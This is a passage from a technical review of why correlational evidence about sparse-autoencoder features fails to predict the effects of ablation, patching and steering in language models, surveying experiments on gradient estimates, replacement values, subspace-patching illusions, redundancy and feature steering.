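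Both conditions can hold in a language model. The dictionary may have no feature for S, and the model's computation adds no noise, so each activation is an exact function of earlier ones. Exact functions are a problem for algorithms that infer causal graphs from data. Suppose the true graph is $X\to Y\to Z$ and Y is a function of X. Then X determines Y, so Y and Z are independent given X, as they would be if Y had no direct influence on Z. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses this example to show that the PC algorithm, a standard method, becomes unreliable. According to *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021), only interventional data can identify such variables. The conditional-dependence graphs that some researchers use to filter out shared causes have the same weakness. If A copies S exactly, the covariance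 matrix has no inverse and the partial correlation is undefined. If A copies S almost exactly, the estimate depends on the few inputs where they differ.

The order of the layers gives some causal information. A feature in layer 9 can't influence one in layer 5 on the same forward pass, so any effect between them must run from layer 5 to layer 9. But their co-occurrence doesn't show that there is an effect, because an earlier signal could drive both features.

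More observational data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two models agree on everything that natural inputs can show but disagree on 40% of possible interventions. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) proved in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* that any method that learns only from observation must, in the worst case, get at least 20% of possible interventions wrong. They also trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the ink's hue tracked the digit's size. The classifiers made no errors on held-out pictures, but when the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers' answers disagreed with the digits' shapes in 26% of cases.

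*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theorem behind these examples, the causal hierarchy theorem. It implies that observations almost always leave some questions about interventions open. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves the related result that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is negligible in a precise mathematical sense.

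### What natural activations leave open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) applied this reasoning to SAE features in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Researchers typically choose features by how their activations vary with a behaviour and then steer or ablate them. Guo and colleagues asked whether the evidence used to choose a feature determines the effect of intervening on it.

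Let $H$ be the model's activations at one layer, at every token position after the first, and let $F(H)$ be the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activations. Its first-order effect, averaged over prompts, is

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top\nabla F(H)\big].$$

This is the attribution estimate described earlier, with the gradient $\nabla F$ now covering every direction of $H$.

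Proposition 1 concerns the set $V$ of all directions in which natural activations differ from one another. Pick a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to all of $V$, pick one natural activation $x_1$, and define a second response function:

$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta^\top(x-x_1)$$

For any natural activation $x$, the difference $x-x_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and $F_\zeta$ gives the same outputs as $F$. But its gradient differs from that of $F$ by $\zeta$, which shifts the intervention's effect by $\bar u^\top\zeta$, where $\bar u$ is the average edit. If any part of $\bar u$ lies outside $V$, we can choose $\zeta$ to make the effect any real number. The same shift applies to the full effect of a finite edit.

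In the toy network, for example, the natural values of (S, A) are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), so A always equals S on natural inputs. Ablating A breaks this equality. The output is $6S+3w(A-S)$, and the second term is zero whenever A equals S. The value of $w$ therefore can't be determined from natural inputs, but the effect of ablation depends on it.

Guo and colleagues measured how far real edits take activations outside their natural variation, grouping test prompts by task, answer and length. For steering, a median of more than 99.9% of the edit's length lay outside the directions in which a group's activations varied. But no group had more than eleven prompts, so the differences within a group spanned at most ten dimensions, while the models have 768 to 4,096 dimensions at each position. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that activations across natural text as a whole may vary in many more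 directions. If they varied in every direction, enough data could in principle determine the gradient at natural activations, because the output is a fixed function of the full activation vector. That would require fitting a flexible function in thousands of dimensions, and a table of pairwise correlations is not enough for that.

### Three sources of error

The proposition shows that correlational evidence can be wrong about an intervention, but it doesn't show by how much. To measure that, Guo and colleagues needed to turn a correlation into a prediction. They used a linear probe, a straight line that predicts the output from how far the final token's activation points along a feature's decoder direction. The line's slope times the average change that an intervention makes to this score is the *probe-implied change*, $\rho(\Delta)$. Theorem 1 splits its difference from the first-order effect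 into three parts:

$$\rho(\Delta)-\alpha(\Delta)=\underbrace{s}_{\text{curved response}}+\underbrace{c}_{\text{omitted variables}}-\underbrace{e}_{\text{edit size and sensitivity}}$$

The equation is exact under mild conditions, and Guo and colleagues give a small example of each part.

A linear probe can mispredict the effect of steering when the response is curved. Suppose a score is $-1$ on half the prompts and $+1$ on the other half, and the output is the score's cube. A probe fitted to these two points has a slope of 1, but the cube has a slope of 3 at both points, so the probe predicts a third of the first-order effect of steering. This error disappears if the response is a straight line, or if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction.

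A probe can mispredict the effect of an intervention when it omits a variable that affects the output. If two features always have equal scores but the output depends only on the second, a probe fitted to the first can have a slope of 1 even though steering the first has no effect. As in the fork, the slope reflects the effect of the accompanying feature. The same error arises when an intervention changes a feature at earlier tokens but the probe uses only the last token.

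Ablation makes a larger edit where a feature is more active, and the output may also be more sensitive there. Suppose a score $x$ is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is $x^2/4$. Where the score is 0, both the edit and the slope are 0. Where it is 2, the edit is $-2$ and the slope is 1, so the first-order effect is $-2$. The average first-order effect is therefore $-1$. Multiplying the average edit ($-1$) by the average slope ($1/2$) gives only $-1/2$, because it ignores that large edits and steep slopes occur on the same prompts. Steering avoids this error because it adds the same amount to the score on every prompt.

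### The experiments

Guo and colleagues tested four models (GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), each with one SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included country capitals and languages, people's birthplaces and occupations, antonyms, the last letters of words, and simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 for most of the tests. They selected features mainly with FDFI, which ranks features by their importance for predicting the output and allows for correlations among them.

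For the features that FDFI selected, the first-order effect of steering was typically only 3–5% of the probe's slope. Guo and colleagues then picked 380 feature-task pairs with especially large probe slopes and steered each feature by a quarter of its score's usual spread. The gradient predicted the result almost perfectly, with a median ratio of 1.000 to 1.001, while the probe's slope was about 130 to 400 times too large. The size of the probe's error is more informative than the gradient's accuracy, which was nearly guaranteed because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, and these steps changed the answer's probability by a median of less than 0.1%.

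Ablating single features was a harder test, because the size of the edit depends on the feature's own activation:

| Model | Sign correct, gradient | Sign correct, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.31 |

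The errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, and sign accuracy covers only ablations that changed the output. The probe's sign accuracy of 17–35% is worse than guessing in large part because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The probe predicts zero whenever a feature is inactive at the final token, even if it was active earlier in the prompt.

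They also fitted probes to scores averaged over the whole prompt, which removes nearly all of this blindness. These probes disagreed in sign with the gradient's estimate for about 16% of features on Llama, 34–40% on GPT-2 and roughly half on the Gemma models, and they overstated the size of the effect, typically by a factor of 3 to 18. They therefore do much better than the headline figures suggest, but on the Gemma models they still can't predict whether ablating a feature will help or hurt the answer.

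The choice of evidence also affects which features a researcher would pick. Guo and colleagues used some prompts to select sets of up to ten features, then ablated those sets on other prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was uncertain, and FDFI's sets did better on Gemma 2 2B. The comparison somewhat favours gradient selection because that method targets large ablation effects, which are what the test measures.

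In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first for this task raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The 23rd feature had therefore been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required gradient selection to beat FDFI, so it illustrates those results but isn't further evidence for them.

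### Assumptions that would restore the link

Correlations can determine the effect of an intervention with enough added assumptions. If the activations are Gaussian and vary in every direction, regressing the output on all activation coordinates together gives the average gradient exactly, even if the response is nonlinear. A linear response would also be enough, provided that natural activations vary in the direction of the edit. Neither assumption fits well, because feature activations are far from Gaussian and the models' later layers are nonlinear. Even if one did, a correlation with a single feature would leave out the other variables.

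A weaker assumption is that the response has a limited slope. This would bound the effect of an intervention, but the bound might be too wide to determine even the effect's sign. Guo and colleagues note that limiting how quickly the slope changes doesn't help, because $F_\zeta$ and $F$ differ by a term with constant slope.

Another approach is to make assumptions about noise. Lee and Spekkens describe a case in which one on-off variable copies another with random errors. Suppose A is on for 30% of inputs, and B copies it with a 10% chance of error. B then disagrees with A on 10% of inputs whether A is on or off, but A disagrees with B on 21% of the inputs where B is on and 4.5% of those where it is off. If we assume that the error rate does not depend on the state of the cause, and that there is no hidden common cause, only "A causes B" fits. Language models have no random errors of this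 kind. Treating the influence of all other features on B as noise would require assuming that those features are unrelated to A, and the many correlations in a co-occurrence map are evidence that many of them are related to it.

Many discovery algorithms assume *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it. Exact copies violate this assumption. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains that influences that cancel out also violate it. If S raised the output directly and lowered it by the same amount through A, the output would not vary with A, but ablating A would change it.

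The most useful extra knowledge is knowledge of the mechanism. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) shows that observations can identify the response to an intervention if researchers know how the variable enters the system and if the data vary enough. An interpretability researcher who has a model's weights knows the whole mechanism, and so can in principle work out the effect of an edit even though the activation records don't contain it.

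### Small edits and large edits

With access to the weights, one forward and one backward pass per prompt give the output's slope in every direction at that layer, including directions in which natural text never varies. These slopes distinguish the fork from the chain, because the output's slope with respect to A is 0 in the fork and 6 in the chain. Finding the effect of a small edit, which co-occurrence does not settle, therefore takes little more computation than recording the activations.

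Large edits are harder because the slope can change along the way. For an edit $\delta$,

$$F(H+\delta)-F(H)=\nabla F^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top(\nabla^2F)\,\delta+\cdots$$

The gradient supplies only the first term. The second term depends on the response's curvature and quadruples when the edit doubles. In the third example above, ablation lowers the output by ½ on average. The gradient's estimate was $-1$, while the probe's happened to be exactly right. Theorem 1 compares the probe with the first-order effect, which can differ from the actual effect when the edit is large.

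Guo and colleagues measured how quickly the gradient estimate gets worse as steering gets stronger. When they steered by an amount equal to a feature's largest activation on the test prompts, the estimate was off by more than half its own value for 4–24% of the features FDFI had selected. At five times that amount, the share rose to 65–74%. But the size of the intervention alone doesn't determine the error. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), gradient estimates for patching a model's whole internal state were typically within 0.05–3.8% of the measured effect, depending on the model. The main exception was Gemma 2 9B, which uses a curved function to limit its final scores.

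Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from curvature in the layers after the edit. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the edited component and almost uncorrelated with it, so correcting for the component's own curvature made the estimates worse. Their method computes the second term of the equation directly, which takes about three times as much compute as an ordinary backward pass. Splitting the edit into five steps and correcting at each one cut the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. The size of the second term relative to the first also indicates which estimates need correcting. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead measures some effects exactly and uses them to learn the pattern of errors in the rest.

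These corrections apply to one component at a time, and features can interact when a researcher changes several at once. For the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", Guo and colleagues ablated two different sets of ten features in Gemma 2 9B. According to the summed gradient estimates, "Italian" should have become more likely in both cases, but it became less likely. The single-feature edits they tried on the same prompt had effects close to those predicted.

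Running an ablation gives its exact effect on a prompt, although ablations can mislead in other ways. The difficulty is how many ablations are possible. Separately testing each of the 39 features FDFI selected for this task takes 39 extra forward passes per prompt, and testing every set of ten would take about 636 million.

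## What can ablation, patching and steering get wrong?

In an intervention, the researcher chooses what value replaces the original activation, what else stays fixed, which outcome to measure and which prompts to use. Each choice can change the result, so a measured effect is evidence about that particular change. A claim about how the model works without intervention needs further argument.

### Choosing the replacement value

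Ablation replaces a component's activation with another value, and no replacement is neutral. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can harm performance. *Deletion* removes information that later layers use. *Spoofing* inserts false or inconsistent information, so that the model processes the input as if it were a different one or enters a state that never arose in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects how much the model relied on the component.

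Suppose a component's activation is 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural. *Zero ablation* deletes this distinction, but it also removes a constant of about 10 that later layers may depend on. *Mean ablation* sets the activation to 10, which deletes the distinction but keeps the constant. However, a mean can also be unnatural. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle, so their mean is the circle's centre, which no input produces.

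*Resample ablation* replaces the component's value with its value on another randomly chosen input. The network does produce that value normally, but it may conflict with the rest of the current activations. *Counterfactual ablation*, a form of patching, reduces the conflict by taking the value from a closely matched prompt, but for many behaviours no such prompt exists.

Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which uses the constant that does the least damage:

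$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(X),\,M(X))\big]$$

Here $M_a$ is the model with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its predictions move from the original ones. Any replacement that ignores the input is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, so on average it does at least as much damage as the best constant. Any additional damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

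They compared the methods on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads a sentence like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed a menu to" and should continue with "Anna". For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the standard methods therefore came from spoofing. The choice of method also affected which components looked important. Rankings from zero ablation had a correlation of 0.59 with those from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

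Optimal ablation still depends on the prompts. If every test sentence has a singular subject, the best constant is 9, and the component looks useless.

Zero ablation is more reasonable for SAE features than for attention heads or MLPs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation of heads and MLPs was so disruptive that a working circuit had to include more components. An SAE feature is already zero on most tokens, which is why Mueller makes an exception for SAEs. But zero can still be an abnormal value on a particular prompt. For example, setting a China feature to zero while the features that usually accompany it stay active may create a combination that no text produces.

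### The part the SAE leaves out

If $\varepsilon=x-\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction error, a researcher can ablate feature $j$ in two ways:

$$\text{error kept: } x-a_jd_j \qquad\qquad \text{error dropped: } \hat{x}-a_jd_j = x-a_jd_j-\varepsilon$$

If the researcher keeps the SAE's reconstruction error when ablating a feature, the edit removes only that feature's contribution. If the researcher drops the error and compares the result with the original model, the measured effect also includes the loss of everything the SAE failed to capture. Using the unablated reconstruction as the baseline helps, but later layers still receive different input from what they would in the original model.

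For example, suppose a later neuron outputs $\max(0, z-1)$, where $z$ receives 1 from the feature and 0.5 from the error. In the original model the neuron outputs 0.5, and ablating the feature reduces this to zero. Without the error, $z$ is 1, so the neuron outputs zero both before and after the ablation, and the feature appears to have no effect.

An error that accounts for little of the variance doesn't rule this out, because later layers may be especially sensitive to the missing part. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that SAE reconstructions of one layer's activations differed from the natural distribution by more than natural samples differed from each other. They did not test how often this difference changes the result of an ablation. If the error is kept, as in the feature circuits of Marks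 and colleagues, it may contain part of the concept that the feature represents, in which case ablating the feature removes only part of the concept.

### Leaving the natural range

Patching can produce an unnatural activation even when every number in it comes from a real input. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, for almost any shape the natural activations fill, enough patches of this kind will produce a point outside it. They also observed unnatural activations in language models with several common methods.

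Some departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. In an example from Grant and colleagues, inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The network outputs "A" if any of three later units is active. One of those units computes $\max(0,\,h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$, which is zero for all four natural activations.

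A researcher who wants to turn B into A might add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). For the first B input, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The normally silent unit is now at 0.5 and the other two are at zero. The answer changes to "A" as the researcher predicted, but only because of a unit that plays no part when the network normally recognizes A.

### The subspace-patching illusion

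Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a single direction can produce this kind of misleading success. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3=x$$

In a network with three hidden units and output $2h_2+h_3$, suppose $h_1$ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, $h_2$ could affect the output but is normally always zero, and only $h_3$ carries the signal from input to output. We patch along the direction midway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The runs differ along this direction because of $h_1$, but the patch writes the difference into both units. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. Patching $h_3$ would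 have given the same output, so the output alone can't show which direction the network normally uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that produces a desired answer when patched. Patching along the direction DAS found in the layer 8 MLP removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, but patching the entire MLP slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reversed the preference on average, with or without the equivalent part.

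Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disputed the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that natural activations will usually vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can have an ignored part too. They calculate that $h_3$ itself, in the toy network, keeps only 20% of its effect once its ignored part is removed, so it would also count as illusory.

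The 20% figure holds only if the shortened direction is not rescaled to unit length. With the usual rescaling, both $h_3$ and the misleading direction keep their full effect. The toy network outputs a single number, so all directions have the same non-ignored part up to scale, and this test can't separate good directions from bad ones there. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden units would swap the roles. In GPT-2, the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, so the test can be informative.

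Wu and colleagues also interpret the MLP patch's low success rate, changing the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, as a failure to find any relevant structure. They routinely get much higher rates, such as about 85% on a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components share the signal, so three contributions of this size would together change the answer. The two groups disagree partly about what a patch is for. If the aim is to control the output, any direction that does so is enough, but a claim about the model's normal computation requires evidence that the pathway is active on natural inputs.

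To test the problem with a known correct answer, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and they could be switched off to see which interventions depended on them. For three of the four pathway types, 81–100% of DAS's successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" relied mainly on the planted pathways. The share was 6–25% for the fourth type, in which each neuron stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unnatural. Measuring how far patched activations were from natural ones did not reveal the problem. On this task, the misleading successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were, by two standard distance measures.

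Planted pathways show what an optimiser will exploit, but not how common such pathways are. Liu and Chen therefore tested unmodified models by restricting later neurons to their natural ranges and checking whether the intervention still worked. At most 0.8% of successes from standard methods depended heavily on out-of-range neurons, though the rate was about 30% in one unusual case, when they barred DAS from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B. On the planted pathways, this check caught 80–94% of the misleading successes that used out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that used unnatural combinations of in-range values. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore reassuring about out-of-range neurons but not about unnatural combinations.

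SAE features are probably less exposed to this problem than DAS directions, because SAE training doesn't select directions for their effect on the output. They become more exposed if a researcher steers with thousands of features and keeps the one that produces the desired answer.

### Redundancy and self-repair

The interventions above can make a pathway look more important than it is, but redundancy can make it look less important. Suppose two routes, $R_1$ and $R_2$, each have the value 1 when a behaviour is appropriate and 0 otherwise, and the output is $Y=\min(1,\,R_1+R_2)$.

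| Prompt and intervention | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour appropriate, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate $R_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate $R_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour not appropriate, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activate $R_1$ only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When either of two routes through a network can produce a behaviour alone, removing one has no effect, while removing both stops the behaviour. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and Mueller illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so if a cause must be something without which the bottle would have stayed intact, neither rock was a cause. A researcher who ablates one component at a time and keeps only those with an effect would leave both routes out of the circuit.

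Mueller recommends activating components where they are normally inactive as well as ablating them where they are active. The last row of the table shows why this works. Searching over sets of components would also find the two routes, if there are few enough to test.

In *self-repair*, the second route is inactive until the first one fails. Suppose $R_2$ equals $1-R_1$ whenever the behaviour is appropriate, and the output is their sum. Ablating $R_1$ then activates $R_2$, and the output stays at 1. $R_2$ never fires on these prompts in a recording of natural activations, so a co-occurrence map would also miss its role. Holding $R_2$ at its recorded value during the ablation would reveal the contribution of $R_1$. This does not work under overdetermination, because $R_2$ is already active.

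Other researchers had already found backup attention heads and other forms of self-repair in language models, but in 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of full overdetermination in a large language model. Redundant components more often add to each other's effects, so ablating one causes a small drop, which a researcher may ignore because it falls below the threshold.

A feature can also affect a later feature without visibly affecting the output. Mueller's example is a hiker who sees a falling boulder, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The result of an ablation therefore depends on which outcome the researcher measures. In Pythia 70M, a small model, a published circuit for continuing numbered lists included a layer-3 feature for "the next item", with nothing leading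 into it. Mueller reran the analysis with that feature's activation as the outcome and found a chain from features for individual numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Saying that a feature "causes" a behaviour can mean at least three things, which need different tests.

| Property | Meaning | Test | Common source of error |
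|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The behaviour stops without the feature. | Ablate the feature where the behaviour occurs. | Another route takes over, or the replacement value does damage of its own. |
| Sufficiency | Activating the feature produces the behaviour. | Patch or steer the feature where the behaviour is absent. | An unnatural activation uses a dormant pathway. |
| Specificity | The edit changes this behaviour and little else, and comparable edits don't have the same effect. | Measure unrelated tasks, and repeat the edit with matched controls. | The tasks are too narrow, or the controls differ in size or frequency. |

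In the two-route example, each route is sufficient and neither is necessary. All three properties also depend on the prompts and on the size of the edit.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a small SAE on GPT-2 small's activations for the indirect-object task and found features that fired strongly when a particular name was the correct answer. Ablating one of them reduced the model's preference for the correct name by about 0.7 logits (units of raw score) on prompts where the answer was that feature's name, and had almost no effect on other prompts. The features' effects were therefore specific, but they rarely changed an answer because the model's average preference was 3.7 logits. With fifteen features ablated together, the model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly.

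Munigety attributes this to redundant pathways, but the fifteen-feature result is weak evidence for them. The ten most selective features each corresponded to a different name from a pool of sixteen, so most prompts lost at most one relevant feature. If each feature acts alone, ablating those ten should reduce the average preference by about $\tfrac{10}{16}\times0.67\approx0.42$ logits, which is close to the measured reduction of 0.39. Ablating several features for the same name would be a stronger test of redundancy.

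Munigety also found that the most selective features tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56), although with only ten features a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Rewording the prompts gave a clearer result. The features still fired reliably, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, and the effect for the name Sid fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A feature can therefore still detect a name well after losing most of its influence on the answer.

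### Steering at different strengths

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with that feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied both the strength and the set of features. They added multiples of decoder directions to the original activations at every token, which keeps the part of the activations that the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

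One feature in Qwen3-1.7B fired mainly on text in which the model disclaims having thoughts or feelings. If it simply controlled disclaimers, amplifying it should have produced more of them. In answers to questions about the model's identity, the disclaimers became rarer in both directions:

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

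At +500 the model adopted a contemplative voice and talked about pondering the nature of thought, but much of this text was repetitive. Only 12 of 96 answers passed a stricter test for repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic check for broken text had flagged none of the steered answers. In Gemma 2 2B, steering one feature by −200 reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers and made every answer speak as a collective "we", while the text stayed about as varied as normal. A search through 50 features in Qwen found no further coherent change of this kind, but that doesn't show that such changes are rare, because Qwen's text had already become highly repetitive at the strengths needed to change its style.

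Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered three Qwen features together, associated with philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at −500 produced text laid out like a recipe, with meaningless codes replacing some of the content. By a strict count, 7 of 72 answers contained such codes.

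The combined edit was about twice as large as each single edit, so its size alone might explain the damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore ran several controls of similar size. Suppressing only the philosophy feature at −1000 produced the codes in 1 of 90 answers, random directions produced them in 6 of 2,400, and five other sets of three features produced them in none of 360. Those other sets produced more looping or otherwise broken text than the original three features. The evidence for specificity therefore concerns the kind of damage rather than the amount, and it rests on seven answers.

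The researchers chose the three features because they fire more on introspective questions than on tasks like recipes. They conclude that the features are individually replaceable but jointly necessary for meaningful text. Steering at −500 tests that claim only indirectly, because it subtracts the same amount whether or not a feature is active. If the features are nearly inactive on a recipe, subtracting 500 pushes the model into a state that corresponds to negative feature activations, which natural text doesn't produce. Setting all three to zero would test necessity more directly.

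## Do individual features have the effects their activations suggest?

Researchers who map features assume that those features affect the model's behavior. If ablating a feature changes nothing, or if the feature disappears when someone retrains the SAE, its links to other features reveal little about how the model works.

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that SAE features may not have the effects their activations suggest. They trained small transformers on artificial languages whose rules they had written. In the model for arithmetic, one SAE feature activated exactly when the text needed one more expression to be complete. If the model used this feature to keep count, forcing it on should have made the model stop after one more expression. They set the feature to zero, to its largest value and to the negative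 of that value, but on four prompts that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the model still generated the right number every time. A feature for adjectives in a small fragment of English had equally little effect. Redundancy could explain why setting a feature to zero changed nothing, but it explains less easily why forcing the feature on changed nothing. Menon and colleagues then added a term to SAE training that rewards causal effects, and this often produced features that did change the output.

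### Matches that never fire

A feature can also point in the right direction and still fail to activate. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a toy network that compresses 32 known concepts into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the compressed activations and matched each of the 22 concepts to the feature with the closest decoder direction. Bal then presented each concept alone, ablated its matched feature, and divided the drop in that concept's output by the average change in the other outputs. A high ratio means the feature's effect is specific to its concept.

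In a good SAE, with 4 features active at a time, the median ratio was 169, but 2 of the 22 matched features never fired for their concept. In a degraded SAE, with 13 active at a time, 17 of the 22 never fired, so ablating them did nothing. Across both SAEs, closer matches tended to have more specific effects, with large exceptions. The cosine similarity of a match correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the ratio.

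Researchers often count a concept as recovered when the cosine is at least 0.90. In the abstract, Bal presents the 17 as having passed that test, but in the paper he identifies only one that did, and SAEs with this setting recovered 11% of the concepts on average. Most of the 17 were therefore poor matches that a check of the geometry would already have rejected. When Bal repeated the experiment with a fully reproducible training procedure, the degraded SAE recovered 18 concepts, and only 3 of their features were silent. The good SAE again had 2 silent features out of 22. The degraded SAE's results vary too much between runs to give a reliable rate of silent features.

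The silent features in the second run were nearly perfect geometric matches, with cosines from 0.986 to 0.9998. The toy network stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one feature for the line that each pair shares. SAE activations can't be negative, so the feature fires for only one of the two concepts. Bal's matching rule ignored the sign of the cosine and matched the feature to both. For example, one feature fired every time for concept 1 and never for concept 8, but steering with its direction reversed produced concept 8 with a specificity of 310. Someone monitoring this feature would miss concept 8, although they could still use the feature to steer the network. Checking the sign would have revealed all five silent matches.

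These rates come from a tiny synthetic network and are not estimates for language models. Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. Only 7 had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those 7 features never fired.

### Features for single words

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched a much larger set of features, 3.9 million from six language models, for those that respond to a single token and its variants. Ablating such a feature should lower the model's score for that token. They found candidates by comparing decoder directions with token embeddings, the vectors through which tokens enter the model. They then subtracted each candidate's contribution wherever it fired, and compared the effect with that of ablating random features of similar strength at the same positions.

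| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median drop in the token's score (logits) | Features whose token kept its approximate rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 0.027 | 68% |
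| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 0.003 | 96% |

Ablation lowered the token's score significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layers. But in six of the seven rows, the median drop was below 0.03 logits, which lowers a token's odds by less than 3%. The control medians in those rows were below 0.0005 logits. A minority of features had much larger effects. In an analysis of 26,594 features, ablation changed the score by more than 0.1 logits for 58% of number features, 38% of function-word features (such as those for "the"), and 13% of features for ordinary nouns.

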